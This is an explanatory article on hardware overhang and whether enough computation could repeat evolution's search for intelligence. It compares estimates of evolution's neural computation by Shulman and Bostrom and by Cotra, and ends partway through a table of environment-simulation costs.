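# Hardware overhang and evolution-scale search: could cheap computation let AI developers repeat what evolution did?

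## The argument that enough computation could repeat evolution's search

Natural selection has no foresight and no goal, yet it produced human intelligence. Computers can run processes of the same kind: a program can vary candidate designs at random, test them and keep the ones that do better. Computation has also become steadily cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed. Some writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) combine these facts into an argument. If the price keeps falling, AI developers will eventually be able to pay for a search as large as evolution's, and such a search should arrive at intelligence again, even if nobody understands how minds work. The size of evolution's search would then put a rough ceiling on how hard AI is to build. The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the argument apart most carefully, in Shulman and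 Bostrom (2012), *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

A related term, *hardware overhang*, describes a stock of computing hardware larger than powerful AI turns out to need. Plentiful hardware makes a search that needs a lot of computation possible before anyone knows how to build such a system, and lets the system's owners run a great many copies once it exists.

### Counting computation, and searching by selection

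Researchers measure an amount of computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a computer's speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s (FLOPS in older papers). One FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Japan's K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom gave as the most powerful supercomputer of the time, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. In a year, which is roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds, it would perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^23 is three orders of magnitude larger than 10^20. The quantities in this subject are so large and uncertain that most disagreements are about the exponent.

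An evolutionary algorithm is a program that searches by variation and selection. The general scheme in *Evolutionary Computing* starts with a population of random candidates, each scored by a test called the fitness function. The program then repeatedly selects parents, makes offspring from them by mutation (random changes) and recombination (mixing parts of different parents), scores the offspring, and replaces some of the parents with some of the offspring.

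Watchmaker's *The Power of Evolution*, a guide for programmers, illustrates this with a toy example. Each candidate is a string of 11 characters, all capital letters or spaces, and the target is HELLO WORLD. A string earns one point for each position where it matches the target. Suppose the best string so far is HELLO WQRLD, with 10 points. The program keeps a mutation that turns the Q into an O, which raises the score to 11, and discards one that turns the H into a T, which lowers it to 9. There are 27^11 possible strings, about 5.6 × 10^15, so pure guessing would take quadrillions of tries. A program that changes one random character at a time and keeps only the improvements needs about 900 tries on average, even when every character is wrong at the start.

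That saving depends on the fitness function. If only the complete phrase earned a point, a half-right string would score no better than gibberish, so selection could not favor it and the program would be back to guessing. Likewise, evolution can find human intelligence without extraordinary luck only if a path of small improvements leads there. The toy example understates how much computation a fitness function can require, because comparing 11 letters with a known target takes almost none, and nobody can write down the target for an intelligent system. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a test for intelligence would plausibly have to simulate how each candidate's brain develops, learns and thinks.

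### From Moravec's forecasts to Chalmers's premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) that if something evolved, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult, because evolution works with finite time and resources, as engineers do. Birds, bats and insects, for example, flew long before people did. Moravec also used flight to argue for better hardware. An aircraft with too little power for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to get into the air, but with a strong enough engine even a crude design will fly, and its builders can refine the aerodynamics once they have some experience. By analogy, AI researchers were struggling to perfect their programs on computers that were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow.

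Two years later, Moravec (1978) added in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. He projected that at that pace, a ten-million-dollar machine would be powerful enough for human-level performance by the twenty-first century. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that this performance would require about 10^14 instructions per second and expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

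All these figures are for the computation needed to run one human-level mind. Finding the program for such a mind would take additional computation, and far more of it if evolution is any guide, because vast numbers of nervous systems lived and died before the human one appeared. Moravec expected the program to come from experiment. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) recalls a 1974 scheme to wire together a million single-chip computers, a growing machine that would serve as "a platform to evolve the algorithms". *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes the route to AI as a retracing of evolution's small steps that "demands no great theories or insights". It also reports that the memory of large computers was growing as much each decade as the largest nervous systems had grown every hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast. This comparison covers the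 sizes of machines and brains but leaves out how many designs evolution went through, and a developer who wanted to repeat the search would need enough computation to go through those designs too.

Moravec's critics questioned whether more computing power would lead to intelligence. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It suggests that existing computers might be enough if programmed well enough. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known, a claim the note calls "simply false". The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about Moravec's article of that year. Hanson argued that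 if lack of knowledge holds a field back, there is no particular reason to expect its results to keep pace with processor speeds.

These objections are serious for a forecast based only on the hardware needed to match a single brain, because researchers would still have to find the software. They are weaker against a forecast based on a search large enough to make up for the knowledge researchers lack, but that search would require much more computation.

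The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, left the hardware forecast out and reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A defeater is anything that prevents people from using a capacity they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI. The argument for the second premise is that evolution got its result without intelligence to guide it, so people, who can plan, should get there much faster. Chalmers acknowledged the objections that evolution might have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck.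 Chalmers added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the claim about what evolution did, so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise.

Chalmers thought software was the main obstacle to AI and hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. He described artificial evolution as one possible route to AI, alongside direct programming, machine learning and brain emulation (a close simulation of a brain's internal workings).

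### The two arguments that Shulman and Bostrom separated

Chalmers's second premise can rest on the general ability of engineers or on the prospect of running evolution's method on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom separated these into two arguments with the same first two premises.

| | Argument from problem difficulty | Argument from evolutionary algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Evolution produced human intelligence. | The same. |
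| Premise 2 | Producing it was "non-hard" for evolution. | The same. |
| Premise 3 | If it was non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers. | Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as evolution needed. |
| Premise 4 | If it is not extremely difficult, someone will probably do it before too long. | None. |
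| Conclusion | Engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long. | Evolutionary algorithms will before long produce results comparable to some of evolution's, human-level intelligence included. |

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. In the second, "non-hard" means that evolving intelligence did not take extraordinary luck. If intelligence is non-hard, a smooth path of small improvements runs from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent life. At the other extreme, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that evolution produces intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Observers on that planet would still find that intelligence had evolved there, so the fact that it evolved on Earth does not show which case is true.

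The argument from problem difficulty now depends mostly on its third premise. The reasoning is that if blind selection found a working design for intelligence, such designs cannot be too rare or too well hidden, so engineers should be able to find one too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this requires some optimism about engineers, which has to be supported by evidence from outside evolution. But someone who expects researchers to solve even problems that defeat blind selection doesn't need the argument. The evolutionary record is therefore most useful to someone with moderate confidence in engineers, who expects them to outdo evolution on problems of ordinary difficulty but not on every problem, however hard. Shulman and Bostrom were willing to grant the fourth premise.

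The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less insight from engineers. They would need a good fitness function and a great deal of hardware, and would leave the design to selection. Its third premise is the only one in either argument that concerns computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to check it with numbers. They found that even another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, would not make it possible to simply match the computation in evolution's nervous systems. The premise therefore depends on how much of evolution's work engineers can avoid. They found no firm basis for estimating this and wrote that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Without an estimate, they fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

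Practical results up to the late 2010s gave the argument little support. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy reviewed work with evolutionary algorithms and concluded that the problem's computational complexity was why researchers had not evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. This is evidence against the view that the method was nearly practical on that decade's computers. It is weaker evidence about the argument's premise, which concerns computers able to match the whole of evolution's search.

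### When the search becomes affordable

Whether a developer could afford the search comes down to a comparison between two amounts of computation. The search is affordable when

E × M × L ÷ G ≤ B

where

- E is an estimate of the computation that evolution used, in FLOP;
- M is a correction for whatever that estimate misses;
- L is a correction for luck, the number of Earth-like histories one would expect to run before one of them produced intelligence;
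- G is the efficiency that engineers gain by searching more cleverly than natural selection;
- B is the computation that a developer can buy, which is the budget multiplied by the number of FLOP that a dollar pays for.

As an invented example, if E is 10^40 FLOP, M is 10^2, L is 10^3 and G is 10^15, the search requires 10^30 FLOP. A developer who can buy 10^26 FLOP is four orders of magnitude short. If the price of computation fell tenfold every five years, the pace that Moravec reported in 1978, a constant budget would cover the search after 20 years. If G were instead 10^10, the wait would be 45 years. Each order of magnitude of error in any term moves the date by five years, so if the efficiency gain might be 10^5 or 10^25, the date is uncertain by a century. If L were anything like 10^1000, no fall in prices would make the search affordable.

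Even a favorable result gives only an upper limit on the difficulty of building AI. Carl Shulman, in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, reasons that if evolution can produce a feature, there is a limit to how difficult that feature can be, and that it should be much easier for people wherever intelligent search is much faster than blind search. People have theory, planning and foresight, and they have achieved supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution. Evolutionary algorithms are one way to produce intelligence, and perhaps a poor one. Developers who found a cheaper method first would have no reason to run the evolutionary search, so knowing that they could afford it would not tell us how they built AI or exactly when.

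By the same reasoning, AI may still be easy to build by some other method even if the search needs far more computation than anyone can obtain. The ceiling would then be too high to be of much use in forecasting.

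## How much computation evolution used

Natural selection does no arithmetic, so no measurement of living things gives the term E directly. Researchers instead estimate what it would cost to simulate the nervous systems of the animals that lived while intelligence was evolving. The calculation has three inputs:

E = T × N × c

where

- T is the time since nervous systems first appeared, in seconds;
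- N is the number of neurons (the signaling cells of a nervous system) alive at a typical moment;
- c is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a computer needs to simulate one neuron in real time.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated that evolution used about 10^41 FLOP, which is called the *evolution anchor*. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Shulman and Bostrom had earlier chosen inputs that give between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP, depending on how closely the simulation copies a real neuron.

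### Counting insect brains

Shulman and Bostrom first limited the period to the time since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. They followed a 2008 argument by Shane Legg that the insights that matter for AI may lie in the structure of nervous systems. Computers run on electricity, so engineers do not need to repeat the molecular evolution that gave cells their energy supply. This limit excludes most of the history of life and nearly all of its organisms. Some 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single cells) are alive today, compared with about 10^19 insects.

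The next step is to convert the number of insects into a number of neurons. A honeybee has just under 10^6 neurons, an ant about 250,000 and a fruit fly about 10^5, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To get a high estimate, Shulman and Bostrom assumed every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 in total. They then multiplied by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals, tiny aquatic crustaceans and other animals, so N is 10^25. Humans hardly affect the result, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, less than a ten-millionth of the total.

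A later count suggests that 10^25 is too high by a factor of ten to a hundred. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?*, commissioned by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and last updated in 2018, traces the figure of 10^19 insects to surveys of soil. Most of the animals in those surveys were mites and springtails, tiny relatives of insects with perhaps 5,800 neurons each. If only 1 to 5 percent were as large as a fruit fly, then insects, mites and the like have between 6 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 neurons, well short of 10^24. Roundworms and fish have similar total numbers of neurons, and the total for all animals is between 10^23 and 10^24. The size of a fruit fly's brain matters much less. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are ‘Brainier’ Than Most People Suspect* (2021) reports a count of about 200,000 neurons and other cells, which would at most double the number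 of neurons in the animals as large as fruit flies.

### What one neuron costs

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron model is a set of equations that determines when the spikes occur. One of the simplest is the integrate-and-fire model. It tracks a single number, the voltage v across the cell's membrane, and updates it once per simulated millisecond:

new v = v + I + a − bv

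Here I is the incoming current, and a and b are constants. When v reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and v returns to a fixed value. Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted four arithmetic operations and one comparison with the threshold for each update, so a second of simulated time takes about 5,000 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom used a lower figure, 1,000 FLOP/s, for extremely simple models.

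More realistic models need far more computation. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it needs 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron. Multicompartment models divide each neuron into connected pieces and compute the currents in each, which takes another three to four orders of magnitude more computation. Abstract models that treat whole systems of neurons as units might need two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple models, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s per neuron. The most demanding models therefore need about ten billion times as much computation as the least demanding.

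The right level depends on how much of a neuron's detail contributes to intelligence, which nobody knows. Izhikevich compared models against 20 features of real neurons' firing, such as bursts of spikes and delayed responses. The integrate-and-fire model reproduces so few of them that he called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". His own model has only two variables and takes 13 operations per millisecond, or about 13,000 FLOP/s. With suitable settings, it still reproduces the firing patterns of all known types of neuron in the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. This supports the lower end of the range, at least if spikes are what matters. However, the tests covered single cells responding to pulses of current, and learning also involves changes in the connections between cells.

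Simpler neuron models may also save less computation than these operation counts suggest. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long solved several models with three numerical methods and looked for the time steps that gave accurate answers. The integrate-and-fire model needed the least computation, but the Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich models needed about as much as each other. Much of the apparent hundredfold gap between those two may come from the choice of time step and method.

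### Checking the printed range

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of this neural activity in one year. The replay would run 10^9 times faster than the original, so the computer would need a speed of 10^25 × 10^9 × c, or 10^34 × c. The total in FLOP is that speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| Neuron model | Cost per neuron (FLOP/s) | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
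|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartment | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom printed a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper bound agrees with their inputs, but the lower bound is a thousand times too low. 10^31 FLOP/s would be enough only if simulating a neuron took one arithmetic operation every 17 minutes. They did not show the intermediate steps, so the cause is unclear, although subtracting the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice would produce the printed number.

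The correction strengthens their conclusion about hardware. They started from the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s and assumed that computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s in a century, which is almost exactly the printed lower bound. Reaching 10^34 FLOP/s would take about 120 years.

The figures of 10^31 to 10^44 are the speeds needed for a replay that lasts one year. A computer with ten years available could run at a tenth of the speed and do the same total computation. The range therefore needs to be converted to a total before it is compared with Cotra's 10^41. Without that conversion, Cotra's figure appears to fall near the upper end of the printed range, when it is actually slightly below the bottom of the corrected range.

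### Counting nematodes instead

Cotra built an estimate around nematodes, roundworms that are mostly about a millimeter long or less and live in vast numbers in soil and on the sea floor. Almost all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time when animals split off from other complex life. An online database of evolutionary dates puts that split at about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, and Cotra took 10^21 as a typical population for the whole period. The well-studied nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. Cotra assumed that each animal performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, or roughly one operation per synapse per second. The estimate is then

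10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The population figure is fairly well supported. Eukaryote Writes Blog used surveys of the sea floor at different depths and soil samples from 12 sites around the world, which averaged about 9,900 nematodes per kilogram of dry soil. Together these imply about 4 × 10^20 nematodes. An older claim of several million per square meter of land and sea floor implies about 7 × 10^20.

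Nematodes are a reasonable basis for estimating the computation that led to human intelligence because there are so many of them. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly 300 million times as many as a nematode. But there are about 10^21 nematodes, more than 100 billion for every person, so in total they have hundreds of times as many neurons as people do. The totals are closer in FLOP/s because human neurons have far more synapses. Assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per human brain, Cotra estimates 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the present population of about 7 billion, compared with 10^25 for nematodes. The two totals became close only very recently. Before agriculture, the 10^7 or fewer people alive would have contributed at most 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' total, and for nearly all of the 600 million years covered by the estimate there were no people at all. Cotra thought it likely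 that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems had stayed much the same throughout.

Cotra then turned the single figure into a probability distribution for the computation needed to train a transformative AI model, assuming that evolution is the right guide. She first replaced each input with a range: the length of the period, the size of the population, the activity of a nematode's nervous system, and the efficiency of artificial neural networks compared with brains. She then multiplied the result by a lopsided bell curve over the exponent, with a median of zero, a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the low side. The median therefore stays near 10^41 FLOP, but there is a substantial chance that far less would be enough.

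Because engineers could avoid some of natural selection's waste, Cotra saw reasons to move the whole distribution down, but left it unchanged. One reason was that the estimate might be too low in other ways. It ignores the precursors of true neurons, and for early animals with only a few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. Cotra called leaving the median alone "an easy fudge" to make up for such omissions, and wrote of the inputs, "I have not investigated these estimates very thoroughly". The figure of 10^41 is best treated as a rough calculation that nobody had yet researched in much depth.

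Discussions of the evolution anchor also include another figure, 10^45 FLOP, which is easy to mistake for Cotra's. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) attributes it to Ege Erdil, who calculated it from the energy Earth receives from the Sun.

### Why the totals differ

Converting Cotra's estimate to neurons makes it easier to compare with Shulman and Bostrom's. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* gives under 300 for the central nervous systems of such animals. Cotra's 10^21 nematodes therefore have about 3 × 10^23 neurons. This is within Eukaryote Writes Blog's range of 10^23 to 10^24, and Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^25 is about 33 times higher.

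The computation per neuron differs by a similar factor. Dividing 10^4 FLOP/s among 302 neurons gives about 33 FLOP/s each, compared with 1,000 in the simple models. Shulman and Bostrom also assumed about three times as many seconds. Together, the differences in neurons, computation per neuron and time account for the roughly 3,000-fold gap between Cotra's 10^41 and the 3 × 10^44 that simple neuron models imply.

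With the abstract models that need the least computation, the two totals nearly agree, at 10^41 and 3 × 10^41. Shulman and Bostrom count more neurons but assume only 1 FLOP/s for each, and these differences happen to cancel out. The agreement is therefore mostly a coincidence and does little to confirm either figure.

Counting by synapse captures differences between species that a single figure for every neuron ignores. A neuron in *C. elegans* has about 25 synapses on average, while one in a human brain has between 1,000 and 12,000. Cotra's figures imply about 12,000 FLOP/s for each human neuron, hundreds of times as much as for a nematode neuron. A uniform figure per neuron therefore overestimates the computation in nematodes or underestimates it in humans.

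### How each input moves the total

The table starts from the evolution anchor and changes one input at a time, then restricts the count to smaller groups of animals. A neuron-year is one neuron living for one year.

| Case | Inputs | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution anchor | 10^16 seconds, 10^21 nematodes, 10^4 FLOP/s each | 10^41 |
| Start a billion years ago | 3 × 10^16 seconds | 3 × 10^41 |
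| Fewer or more nematodes | 10^20 or 10^22 | 10^40 or 10^42 |
| Simple neuron model | 302 neurons per nematode at 1,000 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^42 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 302 neurons at 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^45 |
| Multicompartment model | 302 neurons at 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^48 to 4 × 10^49 |
| All animals, by neuron-years | 1 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years at 1,000 FLOP/s | 3 × 10^42 to 2 × 10^43 |
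| Vertebrates only | 1.5 to 5 × 10^31 neuron-years at 1,000 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^41 to 2 × 10^42 |
| Land vertebrates only | 10^21 neurons for 300 million years at 1,000 FLOP/s | 10^40 |
| Humans only | 10^11 people, 30 years each, 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^35 |
| Direct human lineage only (invented population) | 10^9 fish-sized brains for 10^16 seconds | 5 × 10^34 |

The estimated total depends much less on when nervous systems first evolved than on how neurons are modeled. Starting a billion years ago rather than 500 million changes the total by a factor of about two, but the choice of neuron model can change it by more than seven orders of magnitude.

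Leaving out small-brained animals lowers the estimate less than one might expect. The neuron-year estimates come from Eukaryote Writes Blog, whose low figure for all animals assumes that neurons reached about their present number when insects evolved, 470 million years ago. The high figure assumes that the number of neurons rose and fell with the total mass of plants and animals. Vertebrates account for roughly a tenth of these neuron-years, and fish account for nearly all of that share. The other vertebrates still come to about 10^40 FLOP, only one order of magnitude below the evolution anchor, although this count assumes much more computation per neuron.

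The estimate falls drastically only if the count is limited to humans or their direct ancestors. About 10^11 people have ever lived, and with an average life of 30 years their brains performed roughly 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the evolution anchor. Even this figure depends on how much detail a simulation of the brain includes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates for emulating a human brain, from 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10^25 FLOP/s for a simulation that includes cell chemistry. At those speeds the human total would be between 10^38 and 10^45 FLOP.

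No one knows how many of humanity's direct ancestors were alive at any given time, so their population is a guess. For much of the period they were fish or small land animals. A zebrafish has about 5 million neurons, so a simple simulation of one needs about 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s. If a billion such ancestors were alive at any time, the total over the period would be 5 × 10^34 FLOP. Ten thousand times as many would raise it to 5 × 10^38 FLOP, which is still well below 10^41.

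### What counts as part of the search

Whether to include the nematodes depends on how one defines evolution's search. Modern nematodes are not human ancestors, and selection among them did nothing to improve the human brain, so one could count the direct lineage alone and lower the estimate by about six orders of magnitude. But a blind search cannot identify in advance which branch will lead to intelligence, so it has to explore the others too. A 2022 summary of Cotra's report by the research group Epoch AI accordingly describes evolution as a very large search over possible nervous systems and environments, with the count covering many branches of the tree of life. Including those branches is safer when estimating an upper limit. A developer who plans to follow only the successful branch needs some way to recognize it early, and should count that ability as a gain in efficiency.

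The totals in the table differ by many orders of magnitude for the same animals because they measure the computation needed for a simulation, which depends on how neurons are modeled. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between what evolution took to produce human-level intelligence and what people would need to simulate the process. They also list the assumptions behind Cotra's method, including that the brain activity of every animal with neurons measures what evolution took, and that simulated neurons are an adequate model of that activity. If these assumptions hold, the relevant total comes from the neuron model that uses the least computation while preserving whatever selection needs to act on. Using the neuron-years of Eukaryote Writes Blog, Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron gives 1 to 7 × 10^41 FLOP, and Izhikevich's 13,000 FLOP/s gives 4 × 10^43 to 3 × 10^44. Totals above 10^45 are plausible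 only if the details of membrane currents or cell chemistry are essential.

A count of neural activity also differs from a count of trials. In an evolutionary algorithm, the cost of scoring candidates is

generations × candidates per generation × FLOP to score each candidate.

Evaluating an animal's fitness requires simulating its life. Doubling the lifespan doubles the computation needed per life but halves the number of generations in a given period, so the total computation stays the same while the number of rounds of selection halves. Nematode lifespans range from about 3 days to 15 years, depending on the kind. A constant population of 10^21 nematodes over 10^16 seconds would include 4 × 10^31 lives at the shortest lifespan and 2 × 10^28 at the longest. The simulation would take 10^41 FLOP in both cases, but the short-lived worms would go through about 1,800 times as many rounds of selection.

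Some writers count organisms directly. Shulman and Bostrom quote a very rough 2004 estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. The lower figure is smaller than the number of prokaryotes alive today, so it must be too low if single cells count. Baum wanted to show that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force, and even 10^40 creatures would be far too few for such a search. DNA has four letters, so 10^40 trials could test every sequence of up to 66 letters, while the human genome has about 3 billion. Evolution must have relied on small improvements that built on earlier ones, as the program in the HELLO WORLD example does.

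Baum's number cannot replace E, because trials differ in how much computation they require. A bacterium has no neurons to simulate, while a single human life of 32 years takes about 10^24 FLOP at Cotra's rate. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because the number of neurons is a better guide than the number of animals to the computation needed to score the candidates.

Speed also limits a replay of evolution, because generations have to run one after another, even though a computer can simulate the animals within a generation in parallel. At one generation a year, 600 million years contain 6 × 10^8 generations. A faithful replay in one year would have to complete about 19 generations every second, including the full life of every animal. A developer with enough hardware for 10^41 FLOP could still fail to finish in time if the individual simulations ran too slowly.

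All the estimates of neural activity start with the first neurons. Baum argued that some developments relevant to AI came earlier, because the genome's organization gives an evolutionary algorithm a valuable representation, or way of encoding the designs it varies. By the time nervous systems appeared, selection had been shaping genomes for billions of years. If Baum is right, a simulated search that starts with the first neurons also needs a genetic code as good as the one those animals inherited, and E doesn't include the computation needed to find it.

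## What a count of brain activity leaves out

The evolution anchor counts only the activity of neurons. The animals those neurons belonged to also had bodies, and they lived in a physical world that evolution didn't need to simulate. A developer repeating evolution on a computer would have to simulate every part of that world that affects the animals, such as flowing water and rotting food. The term M in the affordability comparison stands for this missing computation. Published estimates imply values of M from almost exactly 1, which would barely change the total, to about 10^19.

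### What else a simulation needs

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), Nuño Sempere accepted the count of neurons as plausible but objected that it leaves out the environment, which supplies the stimuli that neurons respond to. Sempere compared this to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. To run it, a computer has to keep track of the board as well as the program's neural network. A Go board takes almost no computation, but a planet might take a great deal. Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, suggested that leaving out the environment would be within the estimate's precision if including it added 10 percent to the total, but would be a mistake if it multiplied the total by ten and a disaster if it multiplied it by 10^10.

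Jennifer Lin made a related objection in *a review of the bio anchors report* (2022). As Ahuja and Schmidt summarize it, rerunning evolution requires at least three things besides neurons:

- a complex environment that resembles Earth's over the course of evolution;
- a space of possible brain architectures like the one evolution explored;
- a way to couple those architectures to the environment, for example by simulating the parts of bodies that sense and act.

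Lin did not expect the environment to delay AI development, given the state of virtual reality, but thought that simulating it could take a significant share of the total computation.

The body is easy to overlook because it is part of neither the brain nor the environment. An animal's gut, muscles and immune system help determine whether it survives, and many of its cells respond to their surroundings without involving neurons. A simulation that replaces all this with a simple rule, such as "an animal that eats enough has offspring", takes far less computation but changes which traits selection favors.

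### From a game world to every atom

Sempere gave two examples of worlds that people already simulate, Minecraft, a video game set in a landscape of blocks, and Earth at the precision of current atmospheric models. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation the hardware for each would perform in a billion years. They used a home computer with a peak speed of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for Minecraft and a supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the atmosphere. The totals are 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10^29 FLOP for the atmosphere, both less than a hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor.

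Both totals are rough. Ahuja and Schmidt rounded a billion years down to 10^16 seconds, about a third of the true length. But the atmospheric model simulated a day of weather in 1,518 seconds, so a billion simulated years would take only about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Both corrections are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. Sempere also mentioned a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Running it for 10^16 seconds would add only 6 × 10^32 FLOP.

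These totals are small mainly because the simulated worlds are nearly empty. An atmospheric model simulates wind and rain but not the soil the worms would live in. If 10^21 nematodes shared the Minecraft computer, it could perform only one operation per worm every 63 years.

One reply to Sempere started instead from the amount of computation available. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, a developer can use another 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s on the environment without changing the order of magnitude. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square meters, so every plot of 10 by 10 meters would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what one graphics card provides and enough for fairly detailed physics. Animals, water and air move between plots, so the computers would have to do extra work to keep the boundaries consistent. The reply also suggested saving computation by simulating empty regions in less detail. The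 program would then need to store enough about each region to restore it to a believable state when an animal wandered in.

The answer changes if each animal gets its own share of the hardware. The same budget would give each of 10^10 human-sized animals 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics. If it were split among 10^21 worms, each would get only 4,000 FLOP/s, less than its own nervous system uses. Giving every worm a modest graphics card of 10^11 FLOP/s would take 10^32 FLOP/s, ten million times as much as all the neurons use.

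A simulated worm probably doesn't need a detailed scene, because an animal with 302 neurons couldn't take it in, and most of the computation would go into things it never notices. But soil bacteria and changes in the soil's chemistry affect which worms survive, even if no worm can sense them. Ahuja and Schmidt considered using the limits of human senses to decide how much detail to include, but saw that this would leave out microorganisms and other species that shaped human evolution without being intelligent themselves.

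The highest estimate includes every atom. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, argues that neurons have no special status in evolution. When one person learns, changes in the brain are what make the person more capable, so it makes sense to count brain activity. In evolution, the thing that improves is the DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect the next generation's DNA only through the animal's survival and reproduction. The same is true of its heart, its digestion and the weather. The post therefore counts atoms, at one operation per atom per second:

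10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The post prints the result as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt corrected. They also consider the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and one operation per second much too low, because each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it. Both criticisms are right and suggest that a real atom-by-atom simulation would take far more than 10^60 FLOP. The oceans alone contain about 10^47 atoms, a thousand times as many as the formula includes. Molecular simulations usually advance in steps of around 10^-15 seconds, so each atom would need about 10^15 updates per simulated second.

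The table compares these worlds over 10^16 seconds. M is the total for neurons and environment divided by the 10^41 FLOP for neurons alone.

| Simulated world | Speed (FLOP/s) | Environment total (FLOP) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Minecraft-like world | 5 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^27 | 1 |
| Hardware for an atmospheric model | 4 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^29 | 1 |
| 10^12 FLOP/s for each of 10^10 human-sized animals | 10^22 | 10^38 | 1.001 |
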